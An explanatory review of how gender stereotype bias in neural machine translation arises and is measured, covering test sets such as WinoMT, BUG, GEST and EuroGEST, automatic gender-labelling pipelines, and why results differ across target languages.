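# Stereotype bias in neural machine translation: how it is measured across target languages and why language pairs differ

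## What a stereotyped translation is and why the target language matters

For most of the past decade, machine translation has relied mainly on neural networks, which learn from existing text. Along with vocabulary and grammar, they learn patterns in how people write about women and men, and some of these patterns match social stereotypes. Stereotype bias in translation is a system's tendency to use a stereotype to fill in information the source sentence leaves out, or to let the stereotype override what the sentence states. For example, a system may translate a doctor as a man and a nurse as a woman. Most of the research concerns gender, with much less on nationality, religion and other traits.

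Complaints about gender bias in machine translation predate the present technology. In 2014 Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science, criticised what she called the "masculine default" after a commercial system translated an interview with her. The output repeatedly referred to her as "he", although the text contained several feminine mentions, according to *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021). Schiebinger raised the problem with Google and other language-processing experts, who listened for about 20 minutes and answered, "We can fix that!" *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on gender in translation. It found no fix, and broad agreement that the problem persists in every kind of system, including large language models.

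### How a system arrives at a gender

A neural translation model first cuts the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One part of the network, the encoder, turns these into lists of numbers, and a second part, the decoder, writes the translation one token at a time. At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence and on the tokens already written. For a source sentence w, a target language ℓ and a translation of T tokens v₁ to v_T, the probability of the whole translation is the product of these steps:

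P(v₁ … v_T | w, ℓ) = P(v₁ | w, ℓ) × P(v₂ | v₁, w, ℓ) × … × P(v_T | v₁ … v_{T−1}, w, ℓ)

Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the translations in its training data. The network generates a translation one token at a time, and no step handles gender separately. The first token that shows a person's gender determines which gender the translation gives them. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Italian this token is the article. The same is true in Spanish, where "doctor" is far more probable than "doctora" after "el". The model can use a pronoun that comes late in the source sentence when it chooses the article, because the encoder processes the entire sentence before the decoder writes anything.

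A translation system can exaggerate a skew when it picks words from these probabilities. Suppose a model gives "el" a probability of 0.7 and "la" 0.3 at the start of a sentence about a doctor of unstated gender. A program that always picks the more likely word will write "el" every time. Most systems use beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step. Savoldi and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Roberts and colleagues that beam search, unlike random sampling, favours the more frequent masculine pronouns. The skew in translations therefore depends on how the system picks words as well as on the proportions in the training data.

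A multilingual translation model is a single network trained to translate between many languages. A special token sets the decoder's output language. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020) describes M2M-100, which translates from each of 100 languages into the other 99, a total of 9,900 directions, and was trained on 7.5 billion sentences. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes NLLB-200, which covers 200 languages and about 40,000 directions. Much of its training data came from a program that searched web text for pairs of sentences that seemed to mean the same thing in two languages. These models are useful for comparing target languages because one network translates into all of them, although the last layers of NLLB-200's decoder send different languages through largely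 different parts of the network.

People now also use large language models to translate, alongside these dedicated systems. These models learn mostly from monolingual text and translate when a user asks them to. In 2024, half of the new papers on gender in translation already dealt with them.

### One English sentence, two kinds of target

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019), the first large multilingual study of the problem, uses the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The English nouns have no gender, but the pronoun "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. The nurse's gender is unspecified.

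Spanish normally marks both nouns for gender, so the translator has to choose between "la doctora" and "el doctor", and between "la enfermera" and "el enfermero". Only the feminine is correct for the doctor, though either form is acceptable for the nurse. The biased output in the study uses "el doctor" and "la enfermera", which changes the doctor's gender to fit the stereotype. A Spanish reader may be unable to notice the error, because "her" becomes "le" in this construction, and "le" can refer to a woman or a man.

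The problem does not arise in translation into Finnish. The words for doctor and nurse, "lääkäri" and "sairaanhoitaja", mark no gender, and the pronoun "hän" means both "he" and "she". The Finnish sentence loses the information that the doctor is a woman but cannot misstate her gender, so a system with the same associations between medicine and men would still produce a correct translation. The associations show up in translation from Finnish into English. In February 2025, Savoldi and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate the Finnish for "[he or she] is a doctor, [he or she] is a nurse", and both returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse".

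Human translators also sometimes have to specify a gender that the source text leaves out. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, so the translators into five languages with grammatical gender each had to make the character a man or a woman.

Linguists commonly distinguish genderless languages, "notional gender" languages such as English, and languages with grammatical gender, where nouns belong to classes and other words agree with them. For translation, it helps to divide the last group by whether first-person verbs can also show gender.

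| What the translator has to mark | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns, articles, adjectives | Spanish, French, Italian | Spanish "un buen amigo" / "una buena amiga" (a good friend) |
| These, and some first-person verbs | Russian, Croatian, Slovak | Russian "я плакал" / "я плакала" (I cried) |
| Pronouns and a few nouns | English, Danish | "he" / "she", "actor" / "actress" |
| Almost nothing | Finnish, Turkish, Basque | Turkish "o" for both "he" and "she" |

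The second row matters because languages differ in whether they mark the speaker's gender. "I cried" has no gender in Spanish ("lloré"), while a Russian translation has to use a masculine or feminine form. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) builds a test on such choices, using first-person English sentences such as "I am emotional", which becomes "Som emotívny" (masculine) or "Som emotívna" (feminine) in Slovak. Even closely related languages can differ, as "I like" shows gender in Slovak ("mám rád" / "mám rada") but not in Russian ("я люблю"). The number of gender choices in an English text therefore depends on the target language, and a count of masculine forms in the translation partly reflects that language's grammar.

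"Almost nothing" in the last row allows for some gendered words, such as Basque "andereño" for a female schoolteacher and "maisu" for a male one. Translations out of a genderless language can also show gender bias. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested a range of systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on Basque sentences about people in various occupations, and found a systematic preference for masculine forms in the Spanish and French translations.

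### When there is a right answer

A source sentence is ambiguous when it doesn't specify a person's gender. Gender can be specified by a pronoun, a word like "mother", or, in a language such as German, the form of the noun. The distinction applies to each person separately, so a sentence can specify the doctor's gender but not the nurse's, as in the example above.

A translation has a single correct gender only when the source makes the person's gender clear. When the source is ambiguous, either gender can be correct, as Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2024) note in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, so translating one "engineer" as masculine is not an error. A system that makes nearly every engineer a man is open to objection, but only against some standard, such as equal shares of men and women or the actual make-up of the profession, and choosing that standard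 is partly a moral decision. Sánchez and colleagues would prefer the system to give both versions or let the user decide. Google Translate has offered both versions for some short inputs since 2018, but realistic sentences that mention several people can have more than ten possible combinations of genders.

The line between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences is not always clear. A sentence that is ambiguous on its own may be clear after the one before it, but 118 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review worked with single sentences. Some supposedly unambiguous sentences allow a second reading, because "her" might refer to a woman the sentence never mentions. People agree on the intended reading about 95 per cent of the time, which is good enough for testing.

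### Three faults

Stereotyping, defaulting to masculine forms and ignoring the gender of a pronoun in the source are separate faults, but a single translation can have all three.

Stereotyping means that the gender in the output varies with the stereotype attached to an occupation, trait or activity. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Google Translate rendered "You are beautiful" as "tu es belle", with a feminine adjective, and "you are smart" as "tu es intelligent", with a masculine one. Neither translation is wrong, but neither English sentence specifies gender, so the difference can only come from the adjective.

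The masculine default is a tendency to use masculine forms regardless of whom the sentence is about. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. ChatGPT used a masculine form for the partner every time. The stereotype that couples are heterosexual might explain the girl's male partner, but it would have given the boy a female partner, so the masculine form in his sentence suggests the masculine default instead.

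The plainest fault is ignoring a pronoun that identifies a person's gender, which makes the translation misstate what the source says. In 2019 Google Translate turned "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" into a Spanish sentence that kept "she" as "ella" but made the baker male, "el panadero". When Stanovsky and colleagues changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", the output switched to "la panadera". The system could therefore produce the feminine form, but it did so in response to an adjective that people associate with women rather than the pronoun. Similar errors can also occur when the source language marks gender more heavily than English. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), a study of translation from German, shows Google Translate defaulting to a masculine form even though the German grammar made the person's gender clear.

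Those outputs came from older systems, but newer ones make similar mistakes. Manna and colleagues show two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. A farmer referred to as "she" in the English sentence became the masculine "il contadino", and a housekeeper referred to as "he" became the feminine "la governante". The farmer could be a case of stereotyping or of the masculine default, and the sentence gives no way to tell which. A masculine default cannot explain the housekeeper, so stereotyping is the likelier explanation there.

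The faults can also hide one another. A system that writes every person as a man treats engineers and nurses alike, so Pikuliak and colleagues count it as free of stereotyping, though hardly anyone would call it fair. A system that starts to use more feminine forms may use them mostly for nurses and people described as beautiful, so its stereotyping increases as its masculine default decreases.

To distinguish stereotyping from correct reading, researchers sort unambiguous sentences by whether the stated gender matches the stereotype for the role. "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" is pro-stereotypical because people tend to think of librarians as women. Replacing "she" with "he" makes it anti-stereotypical. The Italian translation should use "la bibliotecaria" for the first version and "il bibliotecario" for the second. A system that ignored the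 pronoun and followed the stereotype would get the first version right and the second wrong, so the second is the better test. WinoMT, the English test set behind much of this research, contains equal numbers of pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

### Who bears the cost

Savoldi and colleagues divide the possible harms into two kinds. Representational harm concerns how a text portrays people. A translation may obscure women by using masculine forms, or show them mainly in less prestigious jobs. Fluent output makes this worse because readers may not suspect a mistake. Allocational harm occurs when the system serves some people worse than others, as when a woman has to correct a translation of her own biography and a man does not.

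The second kind can be measured directly. For *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people, professional translators and high-school students, correct Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish or German so that it referred to a woman or to a man. On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed about four times as many edits. Among professionals working from English into Italian, the feminine versions took 36 per cent longer when the English sentence specified the gender and 178 per cent longer for a set of ambiguous sentences. Both sets of sentences came from Wikipedia. The study used only Google Translate, so the gaps may differ for other systems or later versions.

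People who are neither women nor men are largely missing from the evidence. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, 105 treat gender as binary, and the usual tools for detecting gender in a translation recognise little besides masculine and feminine. The target language also matters here, because English has the singular "they", while an explicitly non-binary form in Spanish requires new endings, as in "Elle es une buene amigue", which the Real Academia Española does not accept. Some language models can produce comparable forms in Italian after brief instructions and a few examples, though how well they do so varies considerably between models.

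## Choosing the test sentences

The source sentences in a stereotyping test limit which faults it can detect. A sentence containing "she" can reveal whether a system ignores pronouns, while one that leaves gender open can only show which gender the system prefers. Researchers must also label each sentence beforehand with the gender the stereotype suggests, because the stereotype score depends on that label.

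### WinoMT: written sentences with a pronoun

The 3,888 sentences in WinoMT come from two older sets, Winogender and WinoBias. Both test coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Stanovsky and colleagues combined them after observing that translation into a language with grammatical gender often requires the same decision.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Winogender sentences. Each sentence mentions a worker and another person, and uses a pronoun for one of them. One pair begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". The ending "knew it was too late" makes "she" the paramedic, while "was already dead" makes her the passenger. Each of 60 occupations has two such templates, with two ways of naming the other person ("the passenger" or "someone") and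 three pronouns ("he", "she" and "they"), which gives 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. Ten people read each sentence, and the majority matched the pronoun to the intended person in 718 of the 720.

The other 3,168 sentences come from WinoBias, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each mentions two workers, as in "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." Some, like this one, require knowledge of the world to work out who the pronoun refers to. In others the grammar is enough. If a physician calls a secretary "and tells her" something, "her" cannot refer to the physician. In total, WinoMT has 1,826 sentences with a masculine pronoun, 1,822 with a feminine one and 240 with "they".

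This balance is the set's main strength. A system that translates everyone as a man gets about half of the "he" and "she" sentences right, and it does no better on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. The two halves of WinoBias seem to differ in little else. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compared them on several automatic measures, including one for toxic language, and found no statistically significant difference, though some measures were noisy.

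The stereotype labels are weaker. Zhao and colleagues took 40 occupations from 2017 US labour statistics and called a job stereotypically female if women held more than half of the positions. This cutoff works well for carpenters (2 per cent women) and secretaries (95 per cent), but it also labels salespeople (48 per cent) stereotypically male and editors (52 per cent) stereotypically female, although few people would have a strong expectation about either.

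Women's share of an occupation in employment figures can also differ widely from their share in the text a translation model learns from. Women made up 38.5 per cent of US managers in the employment figures Rudinger and colleagues used, but only about 5 per cent of the managers mentioned in a large collection of web news. Across occupations the two shares had a correlation of 0.67, so labels based on employment figures usually match the direction of the association a system has learned but are a poor guide to its strength.

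The labels also cover only part of WinoMT. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, count 1,584 pro-stereotypical sentences, 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones and 720 that are neither. Winogender has exactly 720 sentences. A stereotype gap on WinoMT therefore depends on the 40 occupations in WinoBias, and the 60 in Winogender contribute only to the other scores.

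In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) try to correct several faults in Winogender. Of Winogender's 120 templates, 89 use a subject pronoun such as "she", 27 a possessive and only 4 an object form such as "him". Some paired templates differ before the pronoun, which can give a system an unintended clue, and some templates contain typing errors. All nine coreference systems tested scored lower on the corrected and enlarged set than on Winogender, by about 10 points on average. Part of the drop comes from the added object pronouns, which are harder to resolve. Translation systems may react differently, but the result is a reason not to give much weight to small differences in WinoMT scores.

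The sentences are also short and artificial, with an average of 14 words and a total vocabulary of 1,868. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that a developer could easily fit a system to them. Rudinger and colleagues note that Winogender can show that a system is biased but cannot prove that it is free of bias. A good score on WinoMT means that the system handles these jobs in these constructions, but the test does not measure how it translates text that calls people emotional or beautiful.

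### BUG: sentences from existing text

To test systems on more natural language, Levy and colleagues searched existing text for sentences in which a job title and a pronoun refer to the same person. They defined 14 grammatical patterns, such as a job title followed by a clause with "himself" or "herself", and searched Wikipedia, medical abstracts and research papers on Covid-19 for matches. They used a list of 183 occupations to filter out nouns that do not refer to people and words such as "princess" that are already gendered. The resulting set, BUG, has 108,419 sentences, about three quarters of them from Wikipedia. The sentences average 31 words, and more than a third contain several pronouns. This variety let Levy and colleagues find that the stereotype gap widens with the number of pronouns, which they could not have learned from WinoMT's uniform sentences.

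Automatic collection introduces errors. Seventeen people checked a sample of about 1,700 sentences and found the assigned gender correct in 85 per cent. In most of the errors, the pattern had linked the pronoun to a person it did not refer to. In "A physician who respects her autonomy", for example, "her" refers to a patient. In "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship", "her" may refer to the ship.

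Such errors can widen the stereotype gap. The sentence doesn't specify the physician's gender, but BUG labels the physician as a woman, so a system that uses a masculine form fails an anti-stereotypical item. If the sentence were about a nurse, a system that used a feminine form would pass a pro-stereotypical item. The gap would grow even though the system had not misinterpreted any pronoun.

BUG also reflects how often people write about men. It has 82,270 sentences with masculine pronouns and 26,149 with feminine ones, roughly three to one. Typically male jobs outnumber typically female jobs by about two to one, and pro-stereotypical sentences outnumber anti-stereotypical ones by about the same ratio. A system that translated every person as male would be right in 76 per cent of BUG. Levy and colleagues say this imbalance is why their systems averaged 69.9 per cent accuracy, against 47.6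 per cent in earlier work on balanced sentences.

The imbalance can even produce a stereotype gap where there is no stereotyping. Consider 240 sentences that fit all three ratios, and a system that uses masculine forms for everyone:

| Pronoun and job | Type | Sentences | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He", typically male job | Pro-stereotypical | 130 | 130 |
| "She", typically female job | Pro-stereotypical | 30 | 0 |
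| "He", typically female job | Anti-stereotypical | 50 | 50 |
| "She", typically male job | Anti-stereotypical | 30 | 0 |

The system gets 130 of 160 pro-stereotypical sentences right (81 per cent) and 50 of 80 anti-stereotypical ones (63 per cent), a gap of about 19 points, even though its output doesn't depend on the job. If each row had 60 sentences, both figures would be 50 per cent. A stereotype gap measured on the whole of BUG therefore mixes stereotyping with the masculine default.

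Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found a similar effect in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. They tested one model on the original biographies and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. Some measures of bias hardly changed, but the correlation between the share of women in a profession and one of the model's gender gaps fell from 0.71 to −0.80 or below, which reversed the apparent direction of the bias. They recommend balanced test sets.

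Levy and colleagues' Balanced BUG subset has 25,844 sentences, with equal totals for the two genders and for the two stereotype labels. Equal totals reduce the effect of the masculine default, but removing it completely requires all four groups in the table to be the same size. Another subset, Gold BUG, contains 1,720 sentences that people have checked, with 1,337 masculine pronouns and 383 feminine ones. Anyone who wants both reliable labels and balance has to cut Gold BUG to a much smaller set.

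### GEST and WiBeMT: stereotypes beyond the job title

GEST covers stereotypes about character and behaviour, and its sentences do not specify gender. Pikuliak and colleagues began with a workshop with five gender experts from universities and non-governmental organisations. A team member with training in sociology then collected more than 100 stereotypes from the literature and grouped them into 16, which the experts reviewed. Seven are about women (for example, that they are emotional, caring or beautiful) and nine are about men (for example, that they are leaders, rational or strong).

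Five professional translators each wrote about 50 sentences for every stereotype. Each sentence had to be gender-neutral in English but require a choice of gender in Slovak. For example, translating "I am emotional" into Slovak requires either the masculine "emotívny" or the feminine "emotívna". Members of the research team then judged whether each sentence seemed male or female before seeing its stereotype. They discarded 323 of the 4,002 sentences and another 114 that were not in the first person singular, which left 3,565.

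GEST's separate categories show which stereotypes affect a system's choice of gender, whereas WinoMT gives one figure for all occupations. The two kinds of stereotype seem to be related. Among 11 language models, Pikuliak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the stereotype score on GEST and a similar score on WinoBias. GEST cannot be used to test whether a system matches the gender of a pronoun, because the masculine and feminine translations of "I am emotional" are both correct.

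A system may also react to single words in a GEST sentence rather than to its meaning. Pikuliak and colleagues examined 166 sentences that express male stereotypes but contain words such as "child", "family" or "partner". Translation systems used masculine forms for 78 per cent of them, compared with 86 per cent for male stereotypes overall and 70 per cent for female ones. The family words thus lowered the masculine rate halfway to the rate for female stereotypes. Negation causes a similar problem. "I did not let my emotions take over" expresses the stereotype that men are tough, but a system may respond mainly to "emotions". A low masculine rate for one stereotype can therefore reflect the topics that the translators happened to choose when they wrote the sentences.

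WiBeMT tests the effect of individual words directly. In *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Troles and Schmid (2021) took the WinoBias sentences and put one of 20 adjectives, such as "brunette" or "eminent", before the job title. They also wrote sentences that combine 99 occupations with 42 verbs, such as "The X dances in the club". The adjective sentences contain a pronoun that indicates the correct gender, while the verb sentences leave gender open. The set has 70,686 sentences, and Troles and Schmid used it only for English to German.

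They chose the adjectives and verbs by calculation. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, learned from the company the word keeps in text, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the words are. In its simplest form the gender score of a word w is

score(w) = cos(w, he) − cos(w, she)

A positive score means the word is closer to "he". Troles and Schmid added up eight versions of this score. The versions used four sets of embeddings and either the two pronouns or longer lists of gendered words such as "mother" and "uncle". They then picked suitable words from the two ends of the ranking. "Sew", "gossip" and "giggle" scored as feminine, and "brawl", "preach" and "gamble" as masculine.

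The method is supported by its scores for occupations, which correlated strongly with the share of women in them. However, it finds words that occur in similar contexts to "he" or "she", which are not necessarily words that people hold stereotypes about. The masculine list, for example, includes "affable" and "retire". WiBeMT also lacks neutral adjectives for comparison. In July 2020, feminine adjectives raised the share of feminine job titles in DeepL's output from 41.7 to 49.5 per cent, but masculine adjectives also raised it, to 44.6 per cent, so part of the change may come from adding any adjective at all.

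### MT-GenEval: the same sentence about a woman and a man

None of these sets includes professional translations to compare the output with. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) provides them for translation from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For Wikipedia sentences about people of one gender, annotators wrote a counterfactual version in which every gendered word changes. "His family moved to the midwest" becomes "Her family moved to the midwest", and "monks" becomes "nuns". Professional translators translated the original sentence and then edited that translation to fit the counterfactual, so the two references differ only where gender requires it. The test set has 300 pairs of sentences for each language.

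Because the sentences in each pair differ only in gender, the pairs can be used to compare overall translation quality for women and men. They have no stereotype labels, so MT-GenEval measures stereotyping with a separate set of 1,100 sentences, each of which mentions one worker whose gender is clear only from the preceding text. In one example, a librarian is run over by a car, and an earlier sentence refers to the librarian as "he". The set has 300 sentences about stereotypically female professions, 300 about stereotypically male ones and 500 about neutral ones, with each group split equally between women and men. A system that translates one sentence at a time can only guess the worker's gender, so a low score may reflect a lack of context rather than a preference for stereotypes.

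Human writers can introduce their own stereotypes. One annotator changed a woman who "trained as a nurse" into a man who trained as a "male nurse", although the instructions ruled this out. The scoring method is also flawed, because it counts a translation as correct if it contains none of the words found only in the wrong-gender reference, so a translation that leaves the person out can pass. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, also required at least one word found only in the right-gender reference. Under this stricter rule, the average accuracy of a version of M2M-100 fell from 58.0 to 44.9 per cent. Some of that fall may be unfair to the system, because the rule can fail a translation for using a correct synonym that is not in the reference.

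### Taking a set to a new target language

Before using any of these sets for another target language, a researcher has to check that the language's grammar forces a choice of gender. Some words offer no such choice, even in languages that mark gender heavily. Stanovsky and colleagues list "sastre" (tailor) in Spanish and "soldat" (soldier) in French as having no feminine form. Some whole sentences can also be translated without marking gender. In the development data for MT-GenEval, professional translators needed a gendered form in every German, French, Arabic, Portuguese and Russian reference, but in only 89 per cent of the Spanish and Italian ones and 85 per cent of the Hindi ones.

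First-person sentences like those in GEST work only if the target language marks the speaker's gender. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that such sentences could also work for Bulgarian, where "I have cried" is "аз съм плакал" for a man and "аз съм плакала" for a woman, and for Japanese, where women and men may use different words for "I". Even in the nine Slavic languages they tested, an average of only 3,016 of the 3,565 sentences gave a usable result, because some translations were gender-neutral and others were faulty or hard to analyse.

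Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) carried out the grammatical check on a large scale in *EuroGEST*, which extends GEST to 30 European languages, including English. For the 20 languages that mark gender on nouns, adjectives or verbs, they put each sentence after "The man said" and again after "The woman said", and translated both versions with Google Translate. An automatic quality check removed poor translations. If the two translations of the original sentence were identical, they classed it as neutral in that language. If only one word differed, by no more than two letters, they kept the two translations as a gendered pair. They discarded the rest. In Italian, "I started my own company when I was 18" was neutral, while "I gave up easily without a fight" produced "arreso" for a man and "arresa" for a woman.

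This process yielded 14,538 gendered pairs, an average of about 730 per language, and 56,497 neutral sentences. Expert translators checked 100 sentences in each language. They agreed with the gender label in 96 per cent of cases and gave the translations an average of 91 points out of 100, though the results for Maltese were worse. The two-letter rule excludes valid pairs in languages that mark gender on several words, as Slavic languages often do. It also includes some sentences about couples in which the gendered word describes the partner rather than the speaker, because Google Translate had treated the couple as heterosexual.

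Rowe and colleagues used EuroGEST to test 24 language models, but not translation systems, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence. Only the gendered pairs would be useful for a translation test, because they identify the English sentences that force a translator to choose a gender in a given language, while the neutral sentences can be translated without that choice.

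The other check is whether the stereotype holds where people speak the language. WinoMT uses US employment figures for all ten of its target languages, including Arabic, Hebrew and Czech, so a "pro-stereotypical" sentence in an Arabic test is one that matches the American workforce. Local labour statistics or ratings by local speakers would give better labels, and would probably reverse the stereotype assigned to some occupations. GEST covers mainly European stereotypes, and Pikuliak and colleagues left out Hindi and Marathi for cultural reasons, although the grammar is partly suitable. They advise anyone using the set outside Europe to review the definitions and edit individual sentences first. The same caution applies to EuroGEST, since many of its languages have speakers on other continents.

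### Which set for which question

| Question | Suitable set | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system follow a pronoun that contradicts a job stereotype? | WinoMT | Stereotype labels for 40 jobs, from US statistics |
| Does it do so in natural text? | Balanced BUG | Roughly 15 per cent of labels may be wrong |
| Which stereotypes affect its choice when gender is open? | GEST | The target language must mark the speaker's gender |
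| Does an adjective or verb change the gender of a job title? | WiBeMT | German only, with no neutral adjectives |
| Does it translate sentences about women as well as those about men? | MT-GenEval, counterfactual pairs | No stereotype labels |
| Can it use gender stated in an earlier sentence? | MT-GenEval, sentences with context | The system must receive the earlier text |
| Which gender stereotypes does a language model reproduce in different European languages? | EuroGEST | Measures probabilities, not translations |

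## Reading gender from the translated sentence

Each WinoMT sentence is labelled with the correct gender for one person, but a researcher must still determine which gender the translation gives that person. Testing one system on eight target languages produces more than 31,000 translations, too many to check by hand, so most studies use software. Stanovsky and colleagues set out the usual method in 2019, and Manna and colleagues were still using it in 2026.

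### One sentence through the pipeline

For "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", WinoMT marks the doctor as the person to check and feminine as the correct gender. The system under test might translate this as "El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento". The translation step fails if the output leaves the person out. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, describe a case where "hairdresser" was translated as a hair salon.

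Next, a program called fast_align links the English words to the Spanish ones. It learns from many sentence pairs which words tend to correspond, and it favours words in similar positions. Stanovsky and colleagues train it on the translations under test, so they need no human translation for comparison. It outputs pairs of word positions, counted from zero. Here "1-1" links "doctor" to "doctor", and "4-6" links "nurse" to "enfermera". If the program mistakenly produced "1-6", the pipeline would read the doctor's gender from "enfermera" and mark this translation as correct.

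The third step follows the alignment link to the word for the person. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* also uses the article, because it often shows gender clearly in Spanish, French and Italian. This step can fail even when the alignment is right. In one Czech translation, the only word referring to the baker is the adjective "pekařovy" ("the baker's"), which Kocmi and colleagues' software could not handle.

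Finally, a morphological analyser, a program that works out a word's grammatical features, identifies the gender. Each language or group of languages needs its own. Stanovsky and colleagues used spaCy for Spanish, French and Italian, other analysers for Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew and German, and a simple rule for Arabic that checks for a letter marking feminine endings. In the example, "el doctor" is masculine, so the translation counts as wrong. If the analyser finds no gender, the label is "unknown".

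### How often the labels are right

To validate the method, Stanovsky and colleagues sampled 100 translations for each system and language and had two native speakers label each one. The software agreed with the human labels 87 per cent of the time on average, and more than 85 per cent of the time for every language and system. This is close to the 90 per cent agreement between the annotators, who disagreed in some cases because the translations were incoherent.

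A later check in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) is less reassuring. The researchers built translation systems and retrained them on extra sentences about women and men. They scored the systems with the WinoMT software and asked fluent speakers to judge 100 translations from each.

| Target language | Original system: software | Original system: people | Retrained system: software | Retrained system: people |
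|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5% | 79% | 85.4% | 93% |
| Italian | 38.8% | 50% | 50.0% | 65% |
| Russian | 34.1% | 80% | 39.0% | 79% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the speakers saw only a sample and accepted translations that could refer to either gender. But such translations made up at most 11 per cent of any set, too few to explain the gap of 46 points for Russian. Agreement of 85 per cent would allow a gap of at most 15 points. The software also shows an improvement of about five points in Russian where the speakers found none, though for German and Italian it detects the same improvement as they did.

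When Kocmi and colleagues extended WinoMT to Czech and Polish, the analyser could not find a gender in 10 to 15 per cent of sentences. They therefore listed the most common translations of each occupation in all their grammatical forms, and used the analyser only when they could not determine the gender from the list. This reduced the share of sentences with no identified gender to below 2 per cent. In a check of 300 translations per language, 96.3 per cent of the gender labels were correct for Czech and 98.8 per cent for Polish.

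The lists identified the gender in all but 284 of 46,656 Czech translations. The analyser was right on only 64.3 per cent of those 284. These were the hardest cases, but the result suggests that much of the error in other languages comes from relying on general-purpose tools. Kocmi and colleagues had no such list for Russian and left about 13 per cent of genders unidentified.

GEST needs a different method because its sentences are in the first person and often contain no noun for the speaker. Pikuliak and colleagues use a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another, and then apply rules for each language to find verbs and adjectives that agree with "I". To test these rules, speakers of the nine Slavic languages checked 540 translations, 180 each from those the rules had labelled masculine, feminine and unknown. When the rules assigned a gender, they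 were right in 98.8 per cent of cases. Of the 180 translations labelled unknown, 140 (77.8 per cent) were gender-neutral, 30 masculine and 10 feminine.

Pikuliak and colleagues also tried a parser-free method that compared each translation with versions produced after "he said" and "she said", but the wording changed too much between versions for this to work. EuroGEST used a similar comparison with a strict filter and did better, with translators agreeing with its labels 94.5 per cent of the time in languages that mark gender.

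### Errors peculiar to a language

Some errors arise from spelling. Hebrew text usually omits vowel marks, and without them the words for a male and a female baker look the same. French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel, which hides its gender. Italian "l'insegnante" can mean a male or a female teacher. Only another word shows which, such as the adjective in "la vecchia insegnante" (the old teacher).

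Other errors come from nouns whose grammatical gender never changes. A French translation that calls a woman "soldat" counts as wrong even though the word has no feminine form. Conversely, Italian "la guardia" (the guard) is grammatically feminine but can refer to a man. Choubey and colleagues show a translation about a male guard that the software marked as wrong for this reason. If the guard had been female, the same translation would have been marked correct, whether or not the system had interpreted the pronoun correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) gives a similar example, the Spanish word for "victim", which is always feminine.

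Researchers have to decide how to score such words. Czech "vedoucí" can mean a male or female supervisor, and Kocmi and colleagues always count it as correct. In Polish, they found 16 roles, including mechanic and surgeon, for which an online grammatical dictionary gave no feminine form. A translator can put "pani" ("Mrs") before the masculine noun, as in "pani weterynarz" for a female vet, and Kocmi and colleagues accept this. Even so, the systems correctly marked women in these roles as feminine in only 1.5 per cent of translations.

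In GEST, half of the 44 errors and missed genders that Pikuliak and colleagues examined came from complicated syntax. For example, "I stay calm" becomes "Zostávam pokojný" or "Zostávam pokojná" in Slovak, where only the adjective shows gender, and the rules did not connect the adjective to the speaker. Another ten involved nouns such as "vedec" (scientist), a masculine form that some women use for themselves although the feminine "vedkyňa" exists. In four cases, all in Belarusian, the parser gave past-tense verbs the wrong gender.

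### When no gender can be read

A translation in which the analysis software finds no gender can be a bad translation, a good neutral one, or a gendered one that the software failed to analyse. WinoMT counts all of these as wrong, while GEST drops them. Kocmi and colleagues explain that counting them as wrong lowers a translation system's score for the analysis software's errors, but dropping them means that each system has a different test set.

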